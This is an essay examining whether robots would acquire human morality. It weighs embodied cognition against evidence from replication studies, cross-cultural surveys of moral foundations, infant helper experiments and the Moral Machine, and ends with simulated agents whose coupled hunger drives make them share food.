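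Another difficulty is that a robot with narrow permissions will often do nothing, and the results on blame suggest that people are especially ready to blame robots for inaction. If it watched the father collapse and waited for instructions, few people would accept the explanation that first aid was outside its role. A sensible set of rules would therefore include some duties, such as calling an ambulance, as well as prohibitions. Each time a robot stood by while someone came to harm, its maker would also face pressure to widen its permissions, and after enough of these cases they might no longer be narrow.

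The rules would also have to cover what the robot says. A robot that understands shame and loneliness could help the family get along, but the son could also ask it what would hurt his father most. Limits on how the robot moves wouldn't stop it from answering.

The manufacturer would also have to decide what to tell the father. In Myers and Everett's experiments, people's trust in an agent depended more on whether they thought it was morally motivated than on whether they thought it understood morality. If the company told him that the robot understood his feelings but didn't share them, he might trust it less. That could be good, since he would have been trusting it for a quality it didn't have. He could still come to rely on the robot the way he relies on his stairlift, because it has worked every day for years and someone answers the phone when it breaks.

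## Whether general intelligence needs a body

Cruz expects intelligent machines to share our moral foundations because he expects them to have bodies. If a machine could be very intelligent without a body, something else would have to make it moral. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that can log in to a pharmacy's website to cancel his elderly father's repeat prescription for heart pills. The father would lose his medicine, just as he would if a robot put the pills out of his reach. The chatbot might refuse, but its refusal would have to come from something other than having a body.

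People who connect intelligence with the body may be making any of three claims:

- Human thought depends on the human body.
- Having a body helps an agent learn.
- Nothing can be generally intelligent without a body.

The prediction depends on the last of these claims, that general intelligence needs a body. If only human thought depended on the body, a machine might think differently. If a body merely helped with learning, engineers might make up for not having one with more data. Most of the evidence from embodied cognition is about people and other animals, so even if it is sound, it may not show that a machine needs a body.

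### Leeches and navigators

Cruz gives the example of the leech, which can't swim properly without feedback from water. This has little bearing on whether algebra needs a body, because swimming is something a body does.

His other main example, from Edwin Hutchins's work on ocean navigation, is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence. Hutchins argues that the thinking that guides a ship happens partly in the navigator's head and partly in the instruments, the postures people adopt to use them, the crew's customs for passing on information, and the habits of attention that an experienced navigator no longer has to think about. A navigator who moved to a ship with unfamiliar instruments and an untrained crew would lose part of what makes her good at her job.

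The example is good evidence that human thinking extends beyond the brain. But much of what it adds to the brain is tools and other people, and a chatbot can also use tools and exchange information with people. A satellite receiver can find a ship's position without a crew, so the human way of navigating isn't the only one.

Cruz concedes something similar. He says a central system that had to represent the body and the outside world, and then compute over those representations, would be doing work that animals avoid, but that embodied cognition doesn't claim this is "metaphysically impossible". He describes the programme as partly a bet about method, that scientists will learn more about intelligence by modelling the brain, body and surroundings together. That method could greatly help people who study leeches and navigators even if a company with a large enough data centre could build a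 mind without a body.

### Smiles, sentences and failed replications

Some of the best-known experiments on embodiment have also failed to replicate. In 1988, Strack, Martin and Stepper had people rate cartoons from 0 to 9 while holding a pen either between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, or with their lips, which produces a pout. The average rating was 5.14 in the smiling group and 4.32 in the pouting group. The result seemed to show that people's faces can affect their feelings even when they don't realize they are smiling.

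In *Registered Replication Report* (Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues, 2016), seventeen laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,894 participants. The average difference was 0.03, and no laboratory found one as large as the original. Wagenmakers and colleagues stress that they tested one procedure, and that facial expressions might still affect feelings in other circumstances.

In *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*, Coles, March and colleagues (2022) brought together supporters and critics of the idea, including Strack, and collected data from 3,878 people in 19 countries. The main analysis used only 1,504 of them, mostly because the researchers left out anyone who showed any awareness of what the study was about. People who copied a photograph of a smiling actor reported feeling 0.49 points happier, on a seven-point scale, than when they kept a neutral face. Those who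 followed instructions to move particular facial muscles felt 0.40 points happier. Holding a pen in the mouth made a difference of only 0.04, which could easily be chance. This rose to 0.14 when the researchers relaxed their exclusion rules, but they had said in advance that this would be a weaker test.

The pen's effect may also depend on what people are rating. In *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces*, people with a pen between their teeth rated happy faces more positively, but the pen did not significantly change their ratings of neutral or angry faces.

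Another famous result, the action-sentence compatibility effect, did worse in replication. If people understand sentences partly by simulating the actions in them, then somebody who hears "Art handed you the pen" should be quicker to move towards their own body than away from it. The original experiment found an advantage of 155 milliseconds, just under 9% of the average response time. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, tested 1,278 people after exclusions and found an effect of essentially zero. None of their 18 laboratories observed it reliably. The team included both researchers who first reported the effect, so experimenter hostility is an unlikely explanation for the failure.

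*Investigating object orientation effects across 18 languages (2025)* tested nearly 4,000 people and found no compelling evidence for another prediction, that readers recognize an object faster when a picture shows it at the angle a sentence implied.

Some results have held up. *Where the 'bad' and the 'good' go (2024)* repeated an earlier experiment with 2,222 people in 12 countries and confirmed that people tend to associate good things with the side of their dominant hand and bad things with the other side. So bodies seem to influence some of the associations people make. A machine without hands might lack this one, but it's hard to see why that would make it less intelligent.

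Cruz knows about the failed pen study and thinks supporters of embodied cognition should never have relied so heavily on poorly designed experiments. The leech and navigator examples don't depend on those experiments, so the programme is still viable without them. But even if every experiment had replicated, they would have added little support for his prediction, because someone who finds a cartoon slightly funnier while smiling can presumably still get the joke with a straight face.

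### Machines with and without bodies

Large AI models with no body of their own now do research mathematics, finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person hours, and work out the rules of interactive puzzles they haven't seen before. The mathematics tests whether a model can find an argument that nobody has given it, and the programming tests whether it can keep to a plan and recover from its own mistakes. The puzzles come closest to open-ended intelligence, because the player has to discover the goal and what each move does by trying things out. None of these tasks involves physical action, but the models that do them are far more general than the chess programs that critics of early AI complained about.

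Robots are improving too, though their results are more modest. In Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes, the humanoid succeeded in 237 of 420 trials under blind evaluation, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robots had already trained on the same kinds of chores elsewhere. The test therefore measured whether they could do familiar chores in unfamiliar homes, not whether they could learn new ones there.

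Robots perform better when their conditions vary less. *WLA³ (2026)* reports an average success rate of 81.9% on six real-world tasks when the researchers varied the lighting, the background and the position of objects. The robot had learned from demonstrations of those same six tasks, so this is an easier test than entering an unfamiliar home. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that a household robot called SeeLight S1 fetched bread, heated fried chicken and served breakfast in under eight minutes in a model apartment in Wuhan. This was a demonstration, with no success rate given. The first 100 of these robots have gone into household testing.

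Figure's earlier humanoid worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for ten months, where it moved more than 90,000 metal parts into position for welding. According to Market Business News, BMW also mentioned extra safety barriers and better 5G coverage. This shows that a robot can do one job for a long time in a place prepared for it, a useful ability but not a very general one.

We can't compare machines' results in mathematics and housework on one scale, but the order in which machines have acquired these skills still matters. If general intelligence had to grow out of bodily skill, we would expect machines to master folding towels before research mathematics, and they have done the reverse.

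Most of the success of Figure's robot in unfamiliar homes depended on pretraining on human behaviour. The network without that pretraining controlled the same hardware, so the improvement came from data about what other bodies do rather than from having a body. This fits the claim that bodily experience is useful to learn from, but the learner may not need to have had the experience itself.

Alper Canberk, a researcher at Sunday Robotics, attributes much of the remaining difficulty to memory. A robot that carries a plate out of the dining room has to remember where the dishwasher is. He told WFTV, in *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, that his team's robot coped better with unfamiliar homes once it could consult a lasting 3D map while it worked. This is one company's account of its own product. It is still slightly awkward for embodied cognition, because supporters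 often hope to explain intelligence with fewer internal representations, and this robot, which already had a body, improved when it was given a better representation.

### What defenders can say

These models learned from text written by people with bodies, which probably explains a lot about why they are so capable. A defender of the premise could point to this, but it doesn't show that a model needs a body of its own, since someone who has never been to sea can learn a good deal about storms from sailors' memoirs.

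The reply also raises a problem for the moral prediction. Cruz expects a machine to acquire our moral foundations from its own situation. But if a model can get its intelligence from human writing without ever being in that situation, it might get its moral standards from that writing too. That would be welcome, but it wouldn't be a result of having a body.

Defenders can also deny that these models are generally intelligent. A chatbot that proves theorems might not be able to deal with a flooded bathroom. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues present another version of their case for vulnerable robots in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They say that current AI still generalizes poorly in open-ended settings, and they think an agent that had to keep itself alive would need to learn how the world works in a way that carried over to new situations.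 They offer a framework for studying this but no results.

Whether the bathroom example counts against the chatbot's intelligence depends on why the chatbot fails. If it can't turn off the tap because it has no hands, that is no more a failure of intelligence than when a person paralysed from the neck down can't do it. She could still tell someone else where to find the valve. Defenders of the view that general intelligence needs a body could fairly reply that she has a living body and years of experience with it. Bad advice about the valve would be stronger evidence against the chatbot if it gave that advice because it didn't understand how water behaves. Defenders therefore need evidence that the chatbot's understanding is poor and that a body would fix it. The robots' failures in unfamiliar homes don't provide this evidence, since the robots had bodies.

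The son also doesn't need a generally intelligent chatbot to cancel the prescription. One that was excellent with computers would be enough, even if it couldn't work a tap.

The most ambitious reply is that these models do have bodies, or something close enough. A program that explores an unfamiliar puzzle perceives its surroundings, acts on them and learns what its actions do. Cruz accepts that thinking as if one had a body is equivalent to having one. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that even an ordinary simulated agent has "a formal level of embodiment", because the rewards it receives from its environment can change how it chooses actions.

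This reply saves the premise. If anything that learns from acting in an environment is embodied, then perhaps every general intelligence must be embodied, because a system that never acted on anything or learned from the result could hardly be general. But a program learning to play a simple video game would also be embodied, without facing any of the conditions that are supposed to produce a shared morality.

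Christov-Moore and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating embodiment as a matter of degree. They point out that much of an ordinary simulated agent, such as its senses and basic actions, is insulated from its environment. An agent that had to gather some resource to keep its eyesight would be more embodied, and a living animal, which the world can alter in almost any way, is even more so. They derive care from strong forms of embodiment. Cruz could do the same and say that only a mortal body in a shared physical world produces shared moral foundations. But then he would have to show that general intelligence requires that kind of body, and the programs that solve puzzles without one would again be evidence against him.

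### What would count against each side

One clear exception would refute the claim that nothing can be generally intelligent without a body. The best candidate would be a system that had never controlled a body but handled a wide range of unfamiliar problems, including physical ones once somebody connected it to a robot. We could reasonably allow it some practice, as we would a person learning to drive a digger.

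OpenAI's GPT Astra directed a humanoid around an unfamiliar kitchen, which is a step in this direction because a general-purpose model controlled a body that was not its own. It isn't a clear exception yet, because a defender could say that the intelligence that mattered was in the ready-made skills the model used.

Evidence could also suggest that general intelligence does need a body. Models without bodies might stop improving at open-ended problems, however much text and video they learned from, while otherwise identical models that had acted through a body kept getting better. The improvement would have to appear in work that doesn't involve moving anything, such as planning a hospital's shifts or noticing that a customer is lying. If the embodied models were better only at physical tasks such as folding towels, the result would show only that physical skills need physical practice. Even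 a broad improvement would mainly show that a body helps. To reasonably conclude that a body is necessary, researchers would need to see many different kinds of bodiless system fail and have a good explanation of why they all did.

To test whether general intelligence needs a body, both sides would have to define "body" and "general intelligence" beforehand. Otherwise, someone who thinks a body is necessary could call a program embodied when it succeeded and disembodied when it failed. Someone who disagrees could call any impressive program generally intelligent, even if it handled practical problems such as a flooded bathroom badly.

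## Whether humans share a common moral foundation

Anyone who wants robots to acquire human morality, through their bodies or their training data, assumes that humans share one. Whether they do depends on how broadly their moral principles are described. In 1987, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues reported that Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Most Europeans would see nothing wrong with either. If a household robot cooked chicken for a bereaved son, a European family might find it kind and a Brahmin family shameful. Both families probably agree that a son should honour his dead father, but that principle is too general to tell the robot whether to cook the chicken.

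Moral foundations theory is meant to explain both moral agreement and disagreement between cultures. It holds that cultures build different rules on the same few intuitions. Researchers who test the theory usually call its sanctity foundation "purity".

### How psychologists test moral foundations theory

In 2013, Haidt and his colleagues set out five criteria for a moral foundation. People have to use it often when they judge others, and it has to produce quick emotional reactions. It should be widespread across cultures, there should be evidence that people are innately prepared for it, and it should fit an established evolutionary explanation. A foundation can be widespread without being universal, so a single culture that lacks one would not refute the theory.

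Most tests of the theory rely on a questionnaire. If care and authority are separate foundations, a person who agrees strongly with one statement about care should tend to agree with the others, and her answers should reveal much less about her views on obedience. Researchers check this with factor analysis. They specify which items belong together, and a program calculates how well that grouping reproduces the correlations in people's answers.

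Sorting the items of the original 30-item questionnaire into five groups fitted people's answers better than sorting them into one or two. But *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fit was well below the usual standards in all the studies it reviews. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes the people psychologists have mostly studied. In most less WEIRD populations, answers to the care items were especially inconsistent with each other, and so were answers to the fairness items. This is surprising because many Western readers would expect to find these two foundations everywhere.

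Comparing countries is harder still. If Egyptians score higher on purity than the Irish, they may value purity more, or they may understand the statements differently. Researchers therefore check for measurement invariance, meaning that the statements work the same way in each country. They test whether the statements form the same groups, whether each statement is equally closely tied to its group, and whether people who value a foundation equally give the same answers. A comparison of Iran and the United States failed all three checks, and the researchers also had trouble translating a statement that some acts are wrong because they are unnatural. Another team tested a shorter questionnaire in 27 countries and concluded that it did not allow meaningful comparisons. In the United Kingdom, two groups, compassion and traditionalism, seemed to describe the answers better than five.

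The evidence is mixed. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (Doğruyol and colleagues, 2019) used the short questionnaire in 30 societies and found support for at least five kinds of moral concern. It also found that the strength of the link between the items and those concerns differed between WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures. Atari and colleagues object to dividing the whole world into those two categories. Still, the results could be reconciled, because people in two countries could share the same five concerns but interpret particular statements differently.

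A questionnaire can't show that an intuition is innate, however well it fits the data. Adults everywhere might value authority because they all grew up with parents. There is also some evidence that people adjust their moral foundations to their politics. A study that followed people over time found that their political views predicted their later scores on the foundations, but their scores did not predict their later politics.

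### The revised questionnaire

Atari and colleagues responded to these problems by writing a new questionnaire. They wrote 116 statements and cut them to 36 over several rounds of surveys. The early rounds had 3,360 participants in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. The main study added 3,902 people in 19 more countries, about 205 in each. A final study of 1,410 people, mostly American, compared the new questionnaire with the old one. Participants rated how well each statement described them on a scale from 1 to 5.

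The biggest change is that fairness became two foundations. Equality is the intuition that people should receive the same treatment and outcomes, and proportionality is the intuition that they should get what they have earned. People's scores on the two were weakly correlated on average (0.21), with correlations ranging from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. A designer who gave a robot a single value called "fairness" would be merging two intuitions that many people hold separately. The difference would matter if, for example, the robot had to divide a cake between a child who had helped to bake it and one who hadn't. The new list keeps care, loyalty, authority and purity, but does not include liberty.

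The new version works better than the old one. The six foundations scored 0.896 across the 19 countries on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. Researchers often ask for at least 0.90, but Atari and colleagues count 0.896 as a good fit. A more flexible model, in which any statement could be tied to any foundation, scored 0.979. Some statements still don't match their intended foundation well. For example, people's answers to the statement that a sports team's strength comes from its members' loyalty to each other were more closely tied to authority than to loyalty.

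Comparisons between countries also became more reliable, except for purity. By convention, comparisons are doubtful if more than 25% of the items' parameters differ between countries. Among the parameters for the baseline level of people's answers, the share that differed was 5.3% for care, 24.6% for loyalty and 39.5% for purity. A statement that the body is like a temple was especially problematic.

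These are the average scores in four of the countries:

| Country | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 |
| Mexico | 3.77 | 2.87 | 3.80 | 3.78 | 3.94 | 2.81 |

Care is a good candidate for common ground, since its average was above the midpoint of the scale in all 19 countries (though only just in Japan). Japan had the lowest average on every foundation except purity, which may have more to do with how people there use rating scales than with their morals. The order of the foundations also varies by country, with care highest in Ireland and authority highest in Mexico. The order depends partly on how easy each statement is to agree with, but that can't explain why it differs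 between countries. According to UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, WEIRD countries endorse purity and loyalty least, and both matter much more in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco.

The connections between the foundations differ too. In American data, care and equality form one cluster and the other four foundations form a second. Psychologists have often treated a similar division, between protecting individuals and binding groups together, as a basic feature of morality. Atari and colleagues found two clusters in only three of their 19 countries, and in Peru one of the clusters consisted of equality and purity. In the other 16, all six foundations formed a single cluster. A robot that had learned the American pattern might wrongly infer an Egyptian grandmother's views on obedience from what she said about kindness.

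Even a sample of 25 populations leaves many people out. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that the participants were all educated enough to complete an online survey. The people whose morality might differ most from a Western student's are among the least likely to complete one.

### Morality as cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry thinks psychologists should derive the list of moral values from a theory instead of collecting candidates. According to his theory of morality as cooperation, morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of living together. Curry uses game theory to identify seven of these problems, and the solutions are to help family, help one's group, return favours, be brave, defer to superiors, divide disputed resources fairly, and respect other people's property. Cruz similarly claims that morality comes from the need to cooperate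 and share, but Curry is much more specific about what morality contains.

In 2019, Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory on anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies. They looked for passages that mentioned any of the seven behaviours and recorded whether people in that society considered the behaviour good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, an island group in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Even this looks like a conflict between two of the seven behaviours, since the thief showed courage but didn't respect property.

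Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to 256 societies in 2024. They built a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven values and had a computer count them in accounts of morality from another 196 societies. Most of the values appeared in most societies, in every region, with small differences by region and by how people got their food. The larger sample makes it less likely that the first result depended on an unusual set of societies. But the method is also cruder, because a count of words about property shows that the subject came up and is weaker evidence of what anyone thought about it.

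Both studies depend on anthropologists, who may have tended to notice moral rules they already recognized. But that would be hard to reconcile with 961 out of 962 judgements, which are probably the best evidence that people everywhere approve of some of the same things. The main limitation is that the 2019 study recorded what people thought of each behaviour on its own. It shows that they approve of helping a brother and of returning a favour, but not which they would do if they had time for only one.

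### Morality as perceived harm

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein go further and reduce the list to harm alone. In their theory of dyadic morality, people judge an act by comparing it with a template in which an agent intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The better the act fits the template, the more immoral it seems. The theory treats violations of loyalty and purity as kinds of harm, such as harm to a group or a soul. People's judgments depend on the harm they perceive, so a Brahmin family could condemn the son's meal because they thought it hurt his dead father, and a European could approve of it because she thought it hurt nobody.

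Haidt's example of the family that ate its dog seems to count against the view that moral judgments rest on perceived harm, because he designed it to be offensive but harmless. Many people still condemn the family but struggle to explain why, which Haidt takes as a sign that any talk of harm is an excuse. In 2014, Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward replied with experiments that asked people whether supposedly harmless offences had a victim. People who had to answer quickly were more likely to say yes. If harm were only an excuse that people worked out later, those with less time should have reported fewer victims. Haidt's defenders can answer that someone who is already disgusted may call an act harmful very quickly, so the experiments don't settle whether the disgust or the perception of harm comes first.

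The case of the dog helps to separate the three theories:

- Moral foundations theory predicts that some people will condemn the family even if they are sure that nobody suffered, because purity is a separate source of judgement.
- Dyadic morality predicts that the condemnation will rise and fall with the harm people perceive. If someone could be persuaded that there was no victim of any kind, she should stop minding.
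- Morality as cooperation has no separate place for purity, so it predicts that a rule against eating dogs will have moral force only where keeping it helps people to cooperate, perhaps by showing that they belong to the same group. It also makes a prediction that has nothing to do with dogs, that no society will treat helping relatives or returning favours as wrong in itself.

The prediction about cooperation has held up best across cultures so far. The most doubtful part of Haidt's list is the claim that purity is a separate foundation. Questionnaire items about purity compare poorly across countries, and studies in the United States and India suggest that purity violations provoke anger and other emotions as well as disgust.

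Dyadic morality is general because people decide for themselves what counts as harm. A designer might like this theory best, because "avoid harm" is a short instruction that nearly everyone would accept. But a robot that knew only that harming people is wrong would still have to learn what people consider harmful, including whether eating chicken can harm a dead man.

### What infants prefer

Adults have had years to learn their values, so psychologists who want to know what is innate study infants. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed six- and ten-month-olds a wooden shape with large eyes that tried to climb a hill and kept failing. Sometimes a second shape pushed it up from behind, and sometimes a third pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered the infant the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.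 When the climber was an object without eyes that never moved by itself, infants showed no such preference, which suggested that they were responding to the help and not just to upward motion. Many people took these results as evidence of an inborn moral sense.

In 2012, Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the climber bounced when it reached the top, so infants might have preferred the helper because they liked the bouncing. When the climber bounced at the bottom, after the hinderer had pushed it down, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin answered that the climber's eyes in Scarf's version did not stay fixed on the top of the hill, so infants may not have understood that it was trying to get there. She later found that infants preferred the helper only when the climber looked uphill as it climbed.

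ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant study together, conducted a much larger test. For *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old and analyzed data from 567. Some infants saw a climber with a goal, and others saw an inanimate object move up or down the hill. In the first group, 49.3% chose the helper, compared with 93% (26 of 28) in the original study. In the second group, 55.9% chose the shape that pushed the object up. Neither group's choices differed reliably from chance. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

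Defenders of the preference point out that the ManyBabies infants watched videos, whereas the original ones watched a live show, and that young infants often learn less from screens. The analysis also excluded nearly half of the infants tested, and the result applies only to the hill scenario. In other studies, infants watched a puppet help or hinder another that was trying to open a box. A 2018 review that combined many such experiments found that about two-thirds of infants chose the helper. In 2025, Alessandra Geraci, Hamlin and colleagues reported that five-day-old babies looked longer at scenes of helping than of hindering.

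These replies have some merit, but the replication is stronger evidence. Many of the earlier studies were small, and journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds an effect. Hamlin helped run the ManyBabies project, so it is harder to dismiss as a careless copy. Newborns may also look longer at something because it is easier to follow, without approving of it. For now, the hill experiment is poor evidence that care is innate.

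Whether untaught infants prefer helpers matters more to moral foundations theory than to engineers, because robots have no infancy. If every human society taught its children to admire helpers, engineers would have a common standard to copy even if infants had no such preference.

### Agreement about values and disagreement about cases

In the Moral Machine experiment, people had to choose between things they value. Edmond Awad and colleagues, including Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, put it online and published the results in 2018. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups could differ in nine ways, including the number of people, their age and sex, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. Bonnefon and colleagues explain that these differences combine into millions of possible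 scenes, which the researchers could explore only because the website went viral. It collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

People in most places preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. This is only a partial moral foundation for cars, because the strength of these preferences varied, and strength matters when two of them conflict. In a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, people had a much weaker preference for saving the young. In a mostly Latin American group, people had a stronger preference for the young and a weaker preference for humans over pets. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were also more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Suppose a car has to choose between a law-abiding old woman and a teenager who ran across on a red light. Two people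 who both want to protect the young and reward obeying the law could still disagree about whom to save, because they weigh those preferences differently.

The participants chose to take part, and many were young men, so the results do not represent humanity as a whole. The scenarios were also artificial, because they specified with certainty who would die. Bonnefon and colleagues add that people can give one answer when asked what a car should do and another when asked what they would want as its passenger. Even one person's values may therefore not settle a case until someone has decided which question to ask.

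Experts also disagree on moral questions. A German national ethics committee could not agree on whether a car should protect its passengers or other road users. People who work in the industry favour passengers more than the public does, perhaps because they feel a duty to their customers. The committee did reject choosing victims by age, although most participants in the Moral Machine experiment would have saved the young.

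### Ranking shared values in one household

A household robot will have to choose whom to help far more often than whom to kill. Suppose it works for an old man whose neighbour drove him to hospital every week last winter. The neighbour has now broken her wrist, and asks whether the robot could spend Saturday morning doing her shopping and cleaning. The old man's daughter wants it the same morning to help her move to a new flat. The robot can't do both jobs properly.

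Everyone involved could accept Curry's whole list and still disagree about whom the robot should help. Helping family is a reason to help the daughter, and returning favours is a reason to help the neighbour. Dividing the morning equally would leave the neighbour with a half-clean kitchen and the daughter with half her furniture on the pavement. The robot could defer to the old man as head of the family, who might send it next door, or to his son, who owns it and might send it to his sister. Moral foundations theory also gives reasons on both sides. Care and proportionality favour the neighbour, who is injured and has earned help, while loyalty favours staying with the family. Counting harms would require the robot to compare an empty fridge with a strained back.

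Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and the finding that people everywhere consider all seven good is compatible with all of them. No fixed ranking would be good enough, because few people would put family first both when a daughter needs an ambulance and when she only wants someone to hold her coat.

The 2023 survey suggests that designers would often fail to fill the gap by giving robots local values, such as one set for Ireland and another for Mexico. Mexico's average for authority was 0.45 higher than Ireland's, but Irish people typically differed from their own average by about 0.91 (the standard deviation). Two neighbouring families in Dublin could easily disagree more than the average Irish person and the average Mexican do.

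Common values are more useful for ruling actions out. When the son orders the robot to put his father's heart pills out of reach, almost everything on these lists counts against him. He would be hurting a relative, taking something that belongs to someone else, and, in many cultures, showing contempt for an elder. The only thing in his favor is his idea of what his father deserves. A designer could therefore forbid the order in nearly any country without working out how people there rank their values. For the same reason, Cruz's suggestion that a machine's morality need only fall within the human range gives the robot very little help on Saturday, since sending the robot to either woman would be well within that range.

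Bonnefon and colleagues describe a sensible way to decide how much weight to give public opinion. If experts agree about what a machine should do and the public is divided, designers should usually follow the experts and explain why. If the experts reasonably disagree, a public consensus can settle the matter, provided researchers have checked that it isn't a prejudice. Experts and the public are each likely to be divided about Saturday, because the answer depends on how heavy the furniture is, what else the neighbour has done for the family, and whether anyone else could help her. The robot should probably tell the family about both requests and let them decide. Its designer would still have to choose whose answer counts if the old man and his son disagree.

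## Whether shared needs and scarce resources produce care

Cruz's three conditions and the argument for giving robots vulnerable bodies leave open whether two robots that share a charger would help each other or compete for it. Researchers have tested how agents in this position behave, mostly in simulation. Their results are easy to misread as evidence of care, because an agent may help another only to get something back, or only because its designer rewarded it for helping.

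### Hunger as a number

The most direct test uses homeostatic reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for bringing its body closer to a preferred state. The agent's drive, *D*, measures how far its body is from that state, and the reward at each step is

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

where *β* is a constant that sets the scale. Suppose the drive is the square of the distance, and a robot's battery is 40 percentage points below its preferred charge. The drive is then 0.4², or 0.16. Charging by 20 points lowers it to 0.04, a drop of 0.12, and the next 20 points lower it by only another 0.04. The robot therefore gains most from charging when it is emptiest, and nothing once it is full.

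In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained pairs of simulated agents in this way to find out when an agent with food would feed one without. They based the setup on an experiment by Frans de Waal in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it.

In the simplest version, one agent, the Possessor, can either eat food or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can't do anything. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends.

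Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor, which differ in their empathy:

| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Counts the Partner's drive as its own |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

In the affective and full conditions, the Possessor has homeostatic coupling, which adds the Partner's drive to its own:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

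The weight *w* was 0.5, so the Partner's hunger counted half as much as the Possessor's.

### Why a coupled agent passes the food

An agent's drive in this environment is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. The calculations below, which are not in the paper, use these numbers and cover only one step ahead.

Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. If the Possessor eats, its next drive is certain to be 0.05. If it passes the food, it has a 10% chance of going hungry, so its expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35. A Possessor that considers only itself should eat, even though it isn't hungry.

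Coupling reverses this and makes passing the food the better choice. Eating leaves the Partner hungry, so the total is 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00, or 1.55, while passing gives an expected total of about 0.37. Passing is better whenever *w*, the weight given to the Partner's hunger, is greater than 0.1, because the Possessor accepts only a 10% chance of hunger to save the Partner from certain hunger.

If both agents are hungry, the coupled Possessor does better by eating first (1.55 against 3.02) and can feed the Partner on the next step.

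Yoshida and Man trained each kind of Possessor 20 times, with runs of up to 2,000 steps. Without empathy, the Possessor rarely passed food, and the runs stayed short. Letting it see the Partner's energy made almost no difference. In the affective and full conditions, it kept both agents going for long periods.

The affective Possessor passed food often, whereas the full one passed it mainly when the Partner needed it. This makes sense because the affective Possessor has to guess whether the Partner is hungry. With a weight of 0.5, a well-fed Possessor should pass the food once the estimated chance that the Partner is hungry exceeds about 11%, and that chance is already 19% after two steps without food.

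### Carrying food and rescuing a partner

The second environment is a row of five positions, with the Partner trapped at the left end and the food at the right. To help, the Possessor has to pick up food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy is now a continuous number with a preferred value of 0. It falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with each meal, and the run ends if either agent's energy goes below −1 or above 1.

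Again, only coupled Possessors learned to feed the Partner. The affective one fed it at many different energy levels, probably because it couldn't see when the Partner was hungry. A care robot like this might give an old man his heart pills twice, because it would be motivated to keep him well but unable to tell whether he had taken them.

In the third environment, both agents move around an open field, and either can collect food, eat it or give it away. This is the closest of the three to a shared predicament, because each agent may need the other. An agent whose energy drops below −0.7 can't move and will starve unless its partner brings food. While both can move, each also has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that puts its energy at −0.7 and immobilizes it. Energy falls by 0.001 per step, so a stranded agent has about 300 steps before its energy reaches −1 and the run ends.

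Agents without coupling did not learn to rescue each other, and their runs stayed short. Yoshida and Man show one coupled agent collecting a food pellet and bringing it to its stranded partner, which could then move again. It isn't clear how much each delivery helped, because the 2025 paper gives the value of a meal in this experiment as 0.1, while an earlier version, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), gives 0.3.

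### Learning to read another agent's need

In these experiments, the full Possessor received the Partner's exact hunger level from the simulator, which also supplied the Partner's true drive for the coupling. People usually have to infer another person's hunger from their face or behaviour. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an "expression", a list of five numbers that its partner could see. Both agents used the same fixed neural network to produce the expression from their own energy.

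The Possessor could observe its own energy and expression, so it could learn to estimate energy from expression. It then estimated the Partner's energy from the Partner's expression and used that estimate to calculate the Partner's drive.

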